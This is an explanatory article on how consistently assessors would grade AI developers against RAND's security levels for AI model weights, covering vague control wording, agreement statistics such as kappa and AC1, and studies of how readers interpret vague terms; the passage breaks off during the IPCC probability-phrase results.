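# How consistently assessors judge loosely worded security recommendations: the case of RAND's security levels for AI model weights

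## What assessors are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a nonprofit US research organisation, proposed five security levels for protecting weights. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and security level 5 (SL5) should stop most of the operations that the most capable states care about most. Each level comes with a list of controls, which are individual security measures that an organisation should have in place.

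AI developers now cite RAND's security levels in their safety policies, and outsiders use them to describe how secure a developer is. Both uses depend on assessors, who examine an organisation and judge whether the recommended controls are in place. Many of these controls use words such as "frequently", or give examples instead of a specific limit, so two competent assessors could grade the same organisation differently. Inter-assessor reliability is the degree to which different assessors give the same verdicts on the same organisation.

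### How RAND built the levels

A rival who wants a leading model but lacks its weights has to repeat the work that produced them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and know-how. A thief who has the weights needs little more than the computing power to run them, which RAND said in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The developer's monitoring and restrictions no longer apply to the stolen copy. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, added that a thief can remove the safety training the developer gave the model before release.

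RAND first sorted attackers' cyber operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. With help from experts, it then scored how feasible each method would be for each class, from 1 to 5. RAND assigned a control against a given method to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method.

| Level | Attackers the level should stop | RAND's examples |
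|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: most professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4: most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
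| SL5 | OC5: most top-priority operations by the top institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

The scoring rule gave only a starting point. The authors then revised the lists over several rounds of consultation, partly to make defences overlap and partly to find compromises where experts' advice conflicted. They acknowledge that this stage followed no strict formula, so an assessor cannot use the scoring rule alone to work out why a control sits at SL3 rather than SL2.

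Each level has two parts, a goal and a benchmark. The goals are listed in the table. For example, a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. The wording is weaker at SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart attackers at the corresponding level. The benchmark is a list of concrete controls that RAND estimates to be the minimum for reaching the goal. Chapter 6 of the report gives these controls as short labels, 26 at SL1 and another 40 at SL2. Appendix B repeats the labels with fuller descriptions, which range from a single sentence to a page or more.

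A company could have every control on RAND's list and still leave open a route of attack that RAND did not think of. It could also lack a listed control and get the same protection by other means, as RAND accepts. In either case, an assessor who judges whether the company meets a level's goal would disagree about the level with one who checks its controls against the list, even if they agreed on all the facts.

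The levels are also cumulative. From SL2 upwards, the first control at each level is that the organisation has implemented all the controls from the levels below. Read literally, this means an organisation missing one SL1 control can't reach any higher level, so a dispute about a minor control can decide the grade.

### Why people grade against a list that was not meant for grading

RAND writes that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. It describes judging which real systems conform as challenging and even controversial. In a separate study of how other high-risk sectors enforce security standards, RAND identifies four things that a compliance regime needs: an institution with the capacity to run it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The 2024 lists could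 serve as a draft of the requirements, but they contain no verification procedure.

RAND nevertheless expected some grading against the levels. Its 2024 report concludes that an organisation can use them to assess whether it "roughly" meets a threshold. AI developers had begun to publish policies that tied stronger models to stronger security, but those policies did not yet contain concrete plans for achieving it. RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint for such plans.

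Developers have adopted RAND's levels with reservations. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's policy on severe risks, defines "security level N" as controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N". A footnote limits this to RAND's goals and principles, leaving out the concrete measures, and quotes RAND's own disclaimer in support. Another footnote calls RAND's framework the most useful reference in the area, though RAND did not design it for the risks discussed there.

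Google has also added a grade of its own. Earlier versions of its policy recommended plain SL2 for models open to dangerous misuse, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the AI policy institute GovAI. The current version recommends "Security Level 2+", which takes SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google says these measures "may include, for example", background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and several others. This is an indicative list, which doesn't settle which measures are required or whether others would do. Google defines the baseline by its goals, so anyone checking a claim to Security Level 2+ would have to judge it against a set of goals and a list of examples. Google recommends level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that automate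 it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, twice recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", once for models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons, and once for models that automate research in key fields. Both are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to promise to follow alone. The company also concedes that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is, and it would like outside bodies to decide which developers' arguments are adequate. Google and Anthropic are two of the companies with such policies. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve.

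People outside the developers also assign them security levels. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US developers to be able to reach SL5. In a May 2025 talk, she estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that this was her own estimate and that nobody publishes such information. It may well have been a good estimate, but she did not present it as the result of going through the controls, so a second expert with a different impression would have had nothing to check it against.

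RAND's experts would probably have disagreed about some of these grades. They largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3, with some wanting the level slightly higher and others slightly lower. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Clearer wording would help more when assessors want to apply the same standard but cannot tell what it is than when they disagree about what stops an intelligence agency.

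### One assessment, step by step

One SL2 control is labelled "Strong access management tools" in Chapter 6. Under Appendix B, the security team has to track which people, devices and services can reach which resources, and remove unneeded permissions "frequently". In a hypothetical example, assessors A and B examine this control at the same developer.

Assessors A and B begin by interpreting the recommendation. If A works from its label, A looks for a suitable software product and is nearly done after finding one. B works from the appendix and asks how often the team removes old permissions. The team does this every quarter, so B has to decide whether that counts as frequent.

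Assessors must next decide what the assessment covers. RAND considered five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an online interface, and installation at another organisation's site. Assessor A might examine only the servers that hold weights, while B might include the office network because RAND lists this control under the security of assets other than weights. If a customer runs the model on its own premises, the assessors must also decide whose permissions count.

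The developer has several thousand accounts, too many for an assessor to check every one. Choosing which accounts, machines or records to check is called evidence sampling. Assessor A takes 30 accounts at random from a list the company provides. Assessor B asks for the accounts of administrators who left in the past year, because those are the most likely to have permissions that someone forgot to remove. B will probably find more problems than A, even at the same company in the same week.

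Even with identical evidence, two assessors can disagree about whether a security measure is sufficient. Suppose A and B both check the same 40 accounts and find two that should have lost access months ago. A accepts the process because it works 95% of the time, but B considers it inadequate because an attacker needs only one forgotten account, and one of these two belonged to an administrator.

Last, each assessor gives a verdict, which is the grade for that control. If the grades on the form are "met", "partly met" and "not met", A and B may both choose "partly met", for different reasons. If the only grades are "met" and "not met", they disagree, though their opinions are the same as before. The number of grades on the form can thus change the measured agreement without any change in the assessors' opinions.

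Differences at one step can also cancel out differences at another. If one assessor reads a control more leniently than a colleague but checks a sample that is harder to pass, the two may still reach the same verdict. Matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence that two assessors understood a control in the same way, and a study that records only verdicts cannot show at which step they differed.

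### Agreement, correctness and strictness

Two assessors can agree and both be wrong. If the developer gave A and B the same list of accounts, and the list left out an old server, both would record the control as met. Their reliability would be perfect even though their verdict was false. Validity is whether a verdict is right. If two assessors contradict each other about a control that is either in place or not, at least one of them is wrong, but their agreement doesn't show that a verdict is valid without some further reason to trust them.

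Validity, meaning whether assessors' judgments are correct, is also much harder to test than agreement. Someone with enough time could check a single control on user accounts by inspecting every account, but the real test of a security level is an attack by the class of attacker it is meant to stop. The absence of detected breaches is weak evidence that a level has been met, since RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. This is one reason why studies of assessment report much more about agreement than about correctness.

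Litzinger (2006), in *Assessing Reliability of Expert Ratings Among Judges Responding to a Survey Instrument*, a thesis on how judges rated the goals of engineering education, distinguished two causes of disagreement. Judges may read an item differently, which is a defect of the item, or they may hold different opinions, which is not a mistake and is worth knowing about, and which no redrafting will remove. In her data, agreement was higher when she compared judges from the same background, industry or teaching. Security assessors might show something similar, since a former intelligence officer and a commercial auditor could both read a sentence correctly and still differ over what should satisfy it.

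Assessors can also differ consistently in strictness. One who always asks for the logs will grade every company lower than one who accepts a manager's word. A single assessor can be inconsistent too, judging the same evidence "met" on Monday and "not met" on Friday. In education, *Human Fallibility* (Haley, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) lists suspected causes of such inconsistency, including the marker's mood, the essay's place in the pile and the quality of the last few essays. Researchers can detect lasting differences in strictness by having several assessors grade the same cases. To detect inconsistency, they have to give one assessor the same evidence twice, far enough apart that the assessor has forgotten the first verdict. Repeat studies are harder to run, but without them researchers cannot tell how much disagreement comes from each problem.

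Haley and colleagues' experiment shows that differences in strictness rarely explain all the disagreement between markers. They had experienced Open University markers grade 50 student answers to each of 18 computing questions, using a detailed marking scheme. Five markers graded most of the questions. On four questions, the worst-agreeing pairs all included marker 4, but the odd one out was marker 1 on another question and marker 5 on yet another. A marker who was simply harsh would have stood out on every question. These markers seem to have differed over particular questions, which an across-the-board correction for harshness would not have fixed.

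### Four ways to put a number on agreement

Suppose assessors A and B each grade the same 100 controls as met or unmet. Both say met on 80 and both say unmet on 5. Only A says met on 10, and only B says met on the remaining 5.

Percent agreement is the share of controls on which the verdicts match, here 80 plus 5 out of 100, or 85%. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance, so two assessors who approved nearly everything without looking would also score well.

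Cohen's kappa is an attempt to discount that luck. A said met on 90 controls in all and B on 85. Had each kept to that rate but handed out verdicts at random, both would have said met on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of controls and both unmet on 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Chance alone would then give 78% agreement. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the assessors covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

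A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By this measure A and B did rather badly.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. It uses the average share of controls that the two assessors called met, which here is 87.5%. With two possible verdicts, estimated chance agreement is twice that share times the remaining share, or 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 ≈ 0.22. AC1 is then (0.85 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22), or about 0.81, which indicates good agreement between A and B.

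The two statistics give different results for the same verdicts because they estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa's allowance for chance is large when the pass rate is high, because two people who nearly always say "met" will nearly always agree by chance. Here that leaves only 22 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. AC1 is instead based on the assumption that when almost every control gets the same verdict, most cases are probably easy and few of the verdicts are guesses. Its allowance for chance is largest when half the controls pass, and it shrinks towards zero as the pass rate nears 100%.

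Two variations show the difference more clearly. In the first, A and B disagree as often as before, but the company is weaker, so about half its controls fail. In the second, B approves all 100 controls without checking them, while A checks them all and fails ten.

| Case | Both met | Both unmet | Only A met | Only B met | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 80 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 | 0.81 |
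| Weaker company | 45 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B approves everything | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 |

For the weaker company, kappa and AC1 coincide. Kappa is more than double its value in the original case, although A and B disagreed on just as many judgements. This illustrates the usual criticism of kappa, that it depends heavily on who was assessed. The last row illustrates the criticism of AC1. When one assessor did nothing, AC1 is 0.89, higher than for the two honest assessors in the original case, while kappa is correctly zero.

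The intraclass correlation was designed more for scores than for yes-or-no verdicts. It divides the variation in a set of ratings into real differences between the things rated, differences in strictness between the judges, and a remainder. The correlation is the share due to the things rated. Its two versions match Litzinger's distinction between judges who give the same scores and judges who only rank things in the same order. Suppose assessor A scores three companies 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, and assessor B scores them 50, 60 and 70. The consistency version is 1 because it ignores the fact that B scores every company ten points lower, while the absolute-agreement version counts that difference and is 0.67. If the pass mark is 65, A passes two companies and B passes one, and only the absolute-agreement figure gives any indication of this disagreement.

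For A and B's original 100 controls, with met coded as 1 and unmet as 0, either version comes to about 0.32, almost the same as kappa, so it is also sensitive to the pass rate. Litzinger explains that when different judges rate each target, the judges' strictness cannot be separated from the rest of the error. Ordinary security assessments usually have this problem because one team assesses one company. A reader can't tell from a low grade alone whether the developer's security was weak or the team was strict.

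These differences matter when comparing results from several studies. Equally careful assessors may produce a kappa of 0.3 in organisations that pass nearly everything and 0.7 in organisations that fail half. Agreement can vary just as widely within a single study. Across Haley and colleagues' 18 questions, AC1 ran from 0.15 to 0.97, and on one question it was 0.01 for one pair of markers and 0.89 for another. The mean of 0.59 hides most of this variation. Small samples also make the estimates less precise. Even with 100 controls, a rough 95% interval around the kappa of 0.32 runs from about 0 to 0.64.

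When a study reports the underlying counts, they are usually more informative than any of the four statistics. In the original case, B passed five controls that A had failed, so B was not simply the stricter of the two. The assessors failed 20 of the 100 controls between them, but they agreed on only 5 of those failures, or 25%. For a developer that wants to know what to repair, or a government that wants to know whether a model is safe from theft, agreement on the failures matters most.

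## Where the wording of RAND's recommendations leaves room for different verdicts

No published study appears to have had several assessors grade one developer against RAND's recommendations, so for now the best evidence on where they would disagree is the wording itself. The examples below again use the hypothetical assessors A and B, and show only that opposite verdicts are defensible. Experiments on vague words give a better idea of how often readers differ.

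### Words of degree and example frequencies

SL3 includes red-teaming, in which an outside team tests the developer's systems by attacking them. RAND recommends that this team have "substantial funding", which Appendix B explains as "significant funding to pull off complicated attacks". Neither phrase gives an amount. Suppose a developer pays its red team $200,000. Assessor A passes the control because none of A's other clients spends as much. Assessor B compares the budget with that of the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, whose operations RAND likens to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. The red team is supposed to simulate such attackers, so B fails the control because its budget is only one-fifth of that maximum.

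B found a standard to judge by elsewhere in the report, but the report gives none for many words of degree. At SL3, someone should "meticulously" sweep the premises for unauthorised devices. A might accept a guard with a checklist, while B expects staff to open the server cabinets and scan for radio signals. For SL5, RAND lists some signs inspectors should look for, such as drill holes and replaced cables. B could use that list, but would then be holding an SL3 company to part of SL5.

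Words about frequency are no more stable. The same word has different numbers attached to it in different controls, and sometimes none:

| Word | Control | Number in Appendix B |
|---|---|---|
| "Frequently" | Sweeps for intruders (SL3) | "e.g., hourly" |
| "Frequently" | Inspections of isolated devices (SL5) | "e.g., weekly" |
| "Routinely" | Sweeps for unauthorised devices (SL3) | "e.g., monthly" |
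| "Routinely" | Internal security reviews (SL1) | "at least once per year" |
| "Frequently" | Removal of unneeded permissions (SL2) | None |
| "Frequent" | Compromise assessment (SL3) | None |

RAND sets an actual limit only for the yearly review. The other numbers are examples, and assessors can reasonably disagree about how binding an example is. If a company's guards patrol every three hours, one assessor can pass it because eight patrols a day is frequent by any ordinary meaning. Another can fail it because the only interval RAND gives for patrols is one hour, and the company's guards patrol a third as often.

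The control in the last row is the vaguest in the table. A compromise assessment is a search for signs that an intruder is already inside the network. Appendix B only repeats the label, "Frequent compromise assessment". At SL4 the search should be "ongoing", so at SL3 it is presumably less than continuous, which could mean anything from a daily scan to a yearly visit by a specialist firm.

### Lists of examples, comparisons and exceptions

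RAND's SL2 control on passwords lists "example rules to be enforced", including at least 60 bits of entropy (a measure of how hard a password is to guess), a change of password every several months and a ban on sharing. The list ends in "etc." Suppose a developer requires very long passwords but never makes staff change them. One assessor could pass the developer because the rules are only examples and the passwords are strong, while another could fail it for dropping one of the few rules RAND named.

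To satisfy B, the developer would have to go against guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid regular forced password changes and require a change only when there is evidence of compromise. RAND's footnote to this control cites an earlier edition, which already advised against routine changes.

SL1 has a similar problem. Its "password best practices" include complexity requirements, "often a number and nonuniform capitalization", but NIST now also prohibits rules that require a mixture of character types. An assessor who reads the description literally would fail a developer that follows NIST, while one who goes by the label "best practices" would pass it, since best practice has changed.

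Lists of desirable traits can also lead to different verdicts. At SL3, hardware should come from suppliers that the developer has reviewed and found "relatively secure", for example by avoiding companies with "allegations of espionage or undermining security". If a newspaper once accused a server manufacturer of espionage and nobody proved it, one assessor may pass a developer that looked into the story and kept the supplier. Another may fail the developer because "allegations" includes unproven ones.

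RAND defines some controls by comparison with the level below. At SL4, it asks for "increased guarding (compared with SL3)", and explains in Appendix B that not even two people together should be able to reach the weights "without further approval or validation". Assessor A counts an automatic fingerprint check as validation. Assessor B thinks the point is to stop two corrupt insiders, who would both pass a fingerprint check, and so expects a third person to approve the visit.

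The comparison with the level below can also conflict with RAND's explanation of it. At SL3 the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger. The SL4 recommendation is "general increased capacity (compared with SL3)", explained in Appendix B as "about 100 people or more". A company with 3,000 employees needs 150 security staff for SL3, so it already meets the SL4 figure, but assessor B could still object that its capacity hasn't increased.

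Exceptions are harder to interpret, because RAND seldom says who decides whether they apply. Developers should disable guest accounts "whenever possible" and enforce security policies through code "whenever feasible", but RAND doesn't say whether a measure that is merely expensive still counts as feasible. At SL4, RAND calls for confidential computing "when available". This technique protects data in a secure area of the chip while the chip processes it. RAND specifies that the secure area must resist physical attack, and notes that the versions then offered on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, did not.

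Suppose a developer owns chips of that kind and leaves the feature switched off. Assessor A accepts the exception because the version RAND specified isn't available, while Assessor B rejects it because the developer isn't using the weaker version that is available.

### Judgement passed to the company or to another standard

At SL3, researchers may not read the weights directly and must work through an approved interface. RAND offers three options: functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, a server that limits how much data can leave it, and a computer cut off from all networks. The security team may reject any of these or add others.

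Suppose the team approves a debugging tool that shows researchers a few weights at a time. Assessor A passes it because RAND left the decision to the team, and the team can show how it decided. Assessor B fails it because RAND also warns that a program that reads one weight can be run repeatedly until it has copied them all.

Delegation can also change what the assessor examines. At SL1, access controls have to cover the code, the main data store, the weights and whatever else the security team designates as sensitive. A team that designates very little has less to protect and will find the control easier to meet.

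Other controls cite an outside standard but don't require strict compliance with it. For SL3, RAND recommends the measures in "NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent", the US list of security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified government information. For SL4, it recommends controls "commensurate with" FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's security programme for cloud services, but doesn't require certification. For SL5, it recommends protection "equivalent to" that of certain top secret material, again without requiring accreditation.

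A US defence rule shows how much room the word "equivalent" can leave. From 2016, contractors that kept sensitive government information with an outside cloud provider had to ensure that the provider met requirements "equivalent" to FedRAMP Moderate, a lower tier. According to Federal News Network's *DoD’s new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers*, there was much debate about what that meant. The Defense Department settled the question only in a memo signed in December 2023, which defined equivalence as 100% compliance with the latest list of requirements, confirmed by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor, with every outstanding fix completed. Before the memo, an assessor could have defended passing a provider that met nearly every requirement and had a plan for the rest. RAND has published no such definition for its own use of "equivalent".

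A single line in RAND's SL3 list adds many requirements by importing NIST SP 800-171. RAND's footnote cites Revision 2, which has 110 requirements according to *Navigating DoD’s CMMC Program Final Rule* (2024), a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. CMMC, the US defence programme for assessing contractors, uses the same revision, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Any disagreement between assessors over those requirements therefore carries over to SL3, and evidence from CMMC and similar assessments is directly relevant to RAND's levels.

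SL3 includes "future implementation" of the measures in CMMC Level 3, which was unfinished when RAND wrote. The Department of Defense has since named 24 additional requirements for that level. One assessor could argue that all 24 now apply, while another could argue that a credible plan to meet them is enough because RAND set no date.

Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reported in July that the Pentagon had halted a planned requirement for outside CMMC certification while keeping self-assessments. RAND borrowed only CMMC's measures, so the halt does not change the SL3 list, but fewer developers would have an outside assessor's CMMC verdict to show.

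One requirement borrowed from another standard seems impossible to meet. SL5 offers two ways to store weights, and one uses a tamperproof enclosure that conforms to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for devices that perform encryption, and *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) lists only four levels. The "6" is probably a mistake. An assessor might substitute Level 4, the highest, or might fail every enclosure because none can conform. RAND adds that conformity may not be sufficient and recommends advice from national security agencies. The problem has little practical effect for now, since a developer can choose the other storage method and RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

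### Properties that no one can observe directly

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It is difficult to decide what counts as a layer, even though these look like the most countable controls in the report. Each layer must be "believed to remain secure" even if attackers have completely broken all the others, and RAND doesn't specify whose belief matters.

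Suppose a developer encrypts its weights and keeps them on a separate network, but the same login system controls both. Assessor A counts two layers, because someone who breaks into the network still has to decrypt the files. Assessor B counts one, because an attacker who takes over the login system gets through both. A could reply that the developer protects the login system separately. Neither can settle the disagreement by inspecting the setup, because whether the layers are independent depends on what would happen in attacks that nobody has yet tried.

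RAND offers a partial test, in which reviewers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. A successful attack would prove B right about a weak layer, but an unsuccessful one would prove much less, because the testers might have lacked time or skill. At SL5 the testers would also have to rule out methods that only the most capable states possess.

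Several controls about people have the same problem. At SL2 it should be "very easy and blameless" to report a lost laptop, and at SL4 the organisation should consistently put security ahead of speed. An assessor can read the policy and interview staff, but employees who fear blame may not admit that to an outsider. One assessor might accept the written policy while another discounts it, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by checking logs.

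### Precise controls and what Appendix B settles

Some of RAND's recommendations are precise. Encryption must be at least 128-bit at SL1 and at least 256-bit at SL2, and two assessors who look at the same settings should find the same number. At SL3, no more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, no more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. Assessors could still disagree about whether to count an administrator who isn't on an access list but could add himself to it, though the dispute would be over a few names rather than the meaning of a word.

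Appendix B also clarifies many of the short labels in Chapter 6. For example, the three labels for software updates are "moderately frequent", "frequent" and "very frequent", which would be nearly useless to assessors without the deadlines in Appendix B.

| Label in Chapter 6 | What Appendix B adds | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| "Moderately frequent" updates (SL1) | Two weeks for corporate devices, or a month in difficult cases | Which cases are difficult |
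| "Frequent" updates (SL2) | For example, 7 days for personal devices and 21 for production systems | Whether the example binds |
| "Very frequent" updates (SL3) | For critical updates, for example, 2 days and 7 days | Whether the example binds, and which updates are critical |
| Guarded data centres (SL2) | Standard cloud providers satisfy this automatically | Which providers are standard |
| "Concrete experience" with advanced attackers (SL3) | At least one person with hands-on experience of state-level attackers | What counts as hands-on |
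| "Elite external team" (SL3) | An "extremely capable" team, often with staff from well-known security groups | Almost all of it |

Two of RAND's figures also don't fit together. Under "Access Control", RAND limits output-limited access to 100 people. Under "Permitted Interfaces", it recommends a hard limit on the number of accounts with such access, "for example 50 accounts". Because SL1 bans shared accounts, 80 researchers would need 80 accounts, which is within the limit of 100 people but over the figure of 50 accounts. The better reading is probably that 100 is the limit and 50 an illustration, but an assessor who had read only one of the passages would have no reason to doubt the figure in it.

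A second conflict, between two of RAND's suggested limits on output, is harder to reconcile. To stop researchers from smuggling out weights, RAND suggests capping the server's total output at, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes a year. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, but a single researcher who used it all would take out 12 gigabytes in a year and exceed the cap. Fifty researchers could take out 600 gigabytes, or 60% of the model. Assessors would therefore reach different verdicts on the same company depending on whether they checked each quota separately or added them up.

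RAND makes the cap even stricter by advising developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the files, since a thief could copy a compressed version. The cap for the same model would then be 1 gigabyte a year. Another of RAND's examples, a server limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, could release about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so it would meet the original cap but exceed the adjusted one.

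### How one doubtful control can decide a level

Because the levels are cumulative, small doubts about single controls can add up to a large doubt about the grade.

Suppose a level has 50 controls, and each assessor passes each one with probability 0.98. The figure is only an illustration. An assessor passes the whole level with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. The two assessors disagree about the level when one passes it and the other doesn't:

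2 × 0.364 × (1 − 0.364) ≈ 0.46

They would agree on 96% of individual controls and still disagree about the level 46% of the time.

Chapter 6 lists more than 50 controls for every level above SL1. With the same 0.98 for each control, the results for the real lists are:

| Level | Controls, including lower levels | One assessor passes the level | Two assessors disagree about the level |
|---|---|---|---|
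| SL1 | 26 | 59% | 48% |
| SL2 | 66 | 26% | 39% |
| SL3 | 106 | 12% | 21% |
| SL4 | 147 | 5% | 10% |
| SL5 | 164 | 4% | 7% |

The two assessors disagree less at the higher levels because both would fail almost every company, though mostly for different reasons. At SL3, each would mark about two controls as failed on average, and the chance that they share even one failed control is only about 4%. The developer would get the same grade from both, but nearly unrelated lists of things to fix. The table counts NIST SP 800-171 as one control, although it contains 110 requirements.

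These calculations assume that all the judgements are independent, both across controls and between the two assessors. Real assessors see much of the same evidence, so they will often fail the same controls. For the level with 50 controls, if B also fails half of the controls that A fails, each assessor still passes the level 36% of the time, but they disagree about it only 29% of the time. If they always failed the same controls, they would never disagree.

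Differences in strictness, by contrast, make disagreement more likely. Suppose half of all assessors pass every control and the other half pass each control with probability 0.96, so the average is still 0.98. Two assessors picked at random would disagree about the level 49% of the time, slightly more than before. If one were lenient and the other strict, they would disagree 87% of the time. But if a company plainly lacks an important control, both assessors will fail the company whatever they think of its other controls.

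An assessor could relax the rule by allowing a few missing controls. RAND gives this some support by describing its lists as a way to see whether a company "consistently falls short" of what experts expect, as opposed to reaching similar goals by slightly different means. With 50 controls and independent judgements, allowing up to two failures would cut disagreement about the level from 46% to about 14%. But RAND also warns that strength in one area does not compensate for a gap in another, because an attacker may need only one way in. The relaxed rule would therefore make assessors more consistent, but it could also lead them to pass a company with an unguarded copy of its weights.

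### Where RAND's own experts disagreed

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, mainly over measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

Experts disagreed in particular about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Yet RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people are among its most precise controls. Two assessors can agree that a company with 90 people in the group limited to 100 has met the control, while one of them still considers the company highly vulnerable to theft.

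RAND reports "overwhelming" agreement that confidential computing matters, but the control applies only "when available", so assessors who agree about its value can still give opposite verdicts on a company that doesn't use it. Litzinger distinguishes between misreading an item and holding a different opinion. Clearer wording could resolve the disagreement over confidential computing, but it wouldn't change anyone's mind about how many people should have access.

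The experts also disagreed about limiting output. Some called such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND observed that, overall, the experts agreed more about which measures belong on the lists than about which ones matter most. That second disagreement doesn't show in a pass-or-fail list, where every control counts the same, but it would reappear if assessors had to decide which missing controls to excuse.

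Similarly, their views on attacks differed relatively little for ordinary digital intrusions, but much more for physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers and the recruitment of insiders. This suggests that assessors with different backgrounds will probably agree more about whether a login system is adequate than about how many guards are enough.

Disagreement about what the text requires can be hard to tell apart from disagreement about whether the requirement is enough. SL3 requires "effective honeypots", decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and RAND notes in the same entry that many experts believe honeypots are ineffective. An assessor who shares that belief could fail every honeypot on the word "effective". The verdict would look like a strict reading of the text but would really be an objection to the control. Asking assessors separately what the text requires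 and whether that is enough would show which kind of disagreement is involved.

### Why RAND kept some of the wording flexible

There are good reasons not to replace every loose phrase with a number. RAND wrote for developers with different systems and for environments ranging from a research cluster to a customer's own building. It notes that general security frameworks have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, while frameworks for a single product or industry tend to be more specific. RAND placed its own lists nearer the specific end. It saw that organisations can follow a vague framework faithfully and remain insecure, and that a rigid one can distract them from their actual weaknesses.

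Threats also change faster than reports. RAND expects its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly, and warns that limits on output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, because a small file takes less time to leak. The password rules are already out of date. If RAND had made regular password changes a firm requirement, assessors would now agree more often, but they would be enforcing a practice that NIST prohibits. RAND has since kept the same general approach in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which covers the techniques behind AI models. It again proposes five cumulative levels, in a framework that RAND calls "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

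This is a strong argument for leaving developers a choice of methods, as with the three interfaces at SL3, but a much weaker one for vague quantities. The SL3 rule on security staff, two dozen people or 5% of headcount, adapts to the size of the company, and every assessor who applies it still gets the same answer. "At least once per year" sets a minimum and lets a company with greater needs do more. "Frequent compromise assessment" could also have had a minimum, without any loss to developers with unusual systems.

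## Experiments on how readers interpret vague terms

A phrase can have two defensible readings even if nearly everyone chooses the same one, so researchers measure how much readers differ by giving many people the same text and comparing their answers. Psychologists have studied words such as "often" since at least the 1940s, including in Hakel's 1968 paper "How often is often?". Words for probability allow a stricter test, because the UN's climate panel has officially defined some of them.

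### Words for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes uncertain findings with a fixed scale of phrases. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand these phrases as the IPCC intends.

The study's 223 volunteers, from the University of Illinois community, read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the report's authors intended and gave the lowest and highest probabilities that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, while another could also open the IPCC's table defining its probability phrases at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range printed beside each phrase, which was the official range for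 one group and a narrower range within it for the other.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words and numbers | Width of readers' ranges, words only | Width of readers' ranges, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% | 26 points | 16 points |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% | 30 points | 23 points |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% | 29 points | 21 points |
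| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% | 23 points | 16 points |

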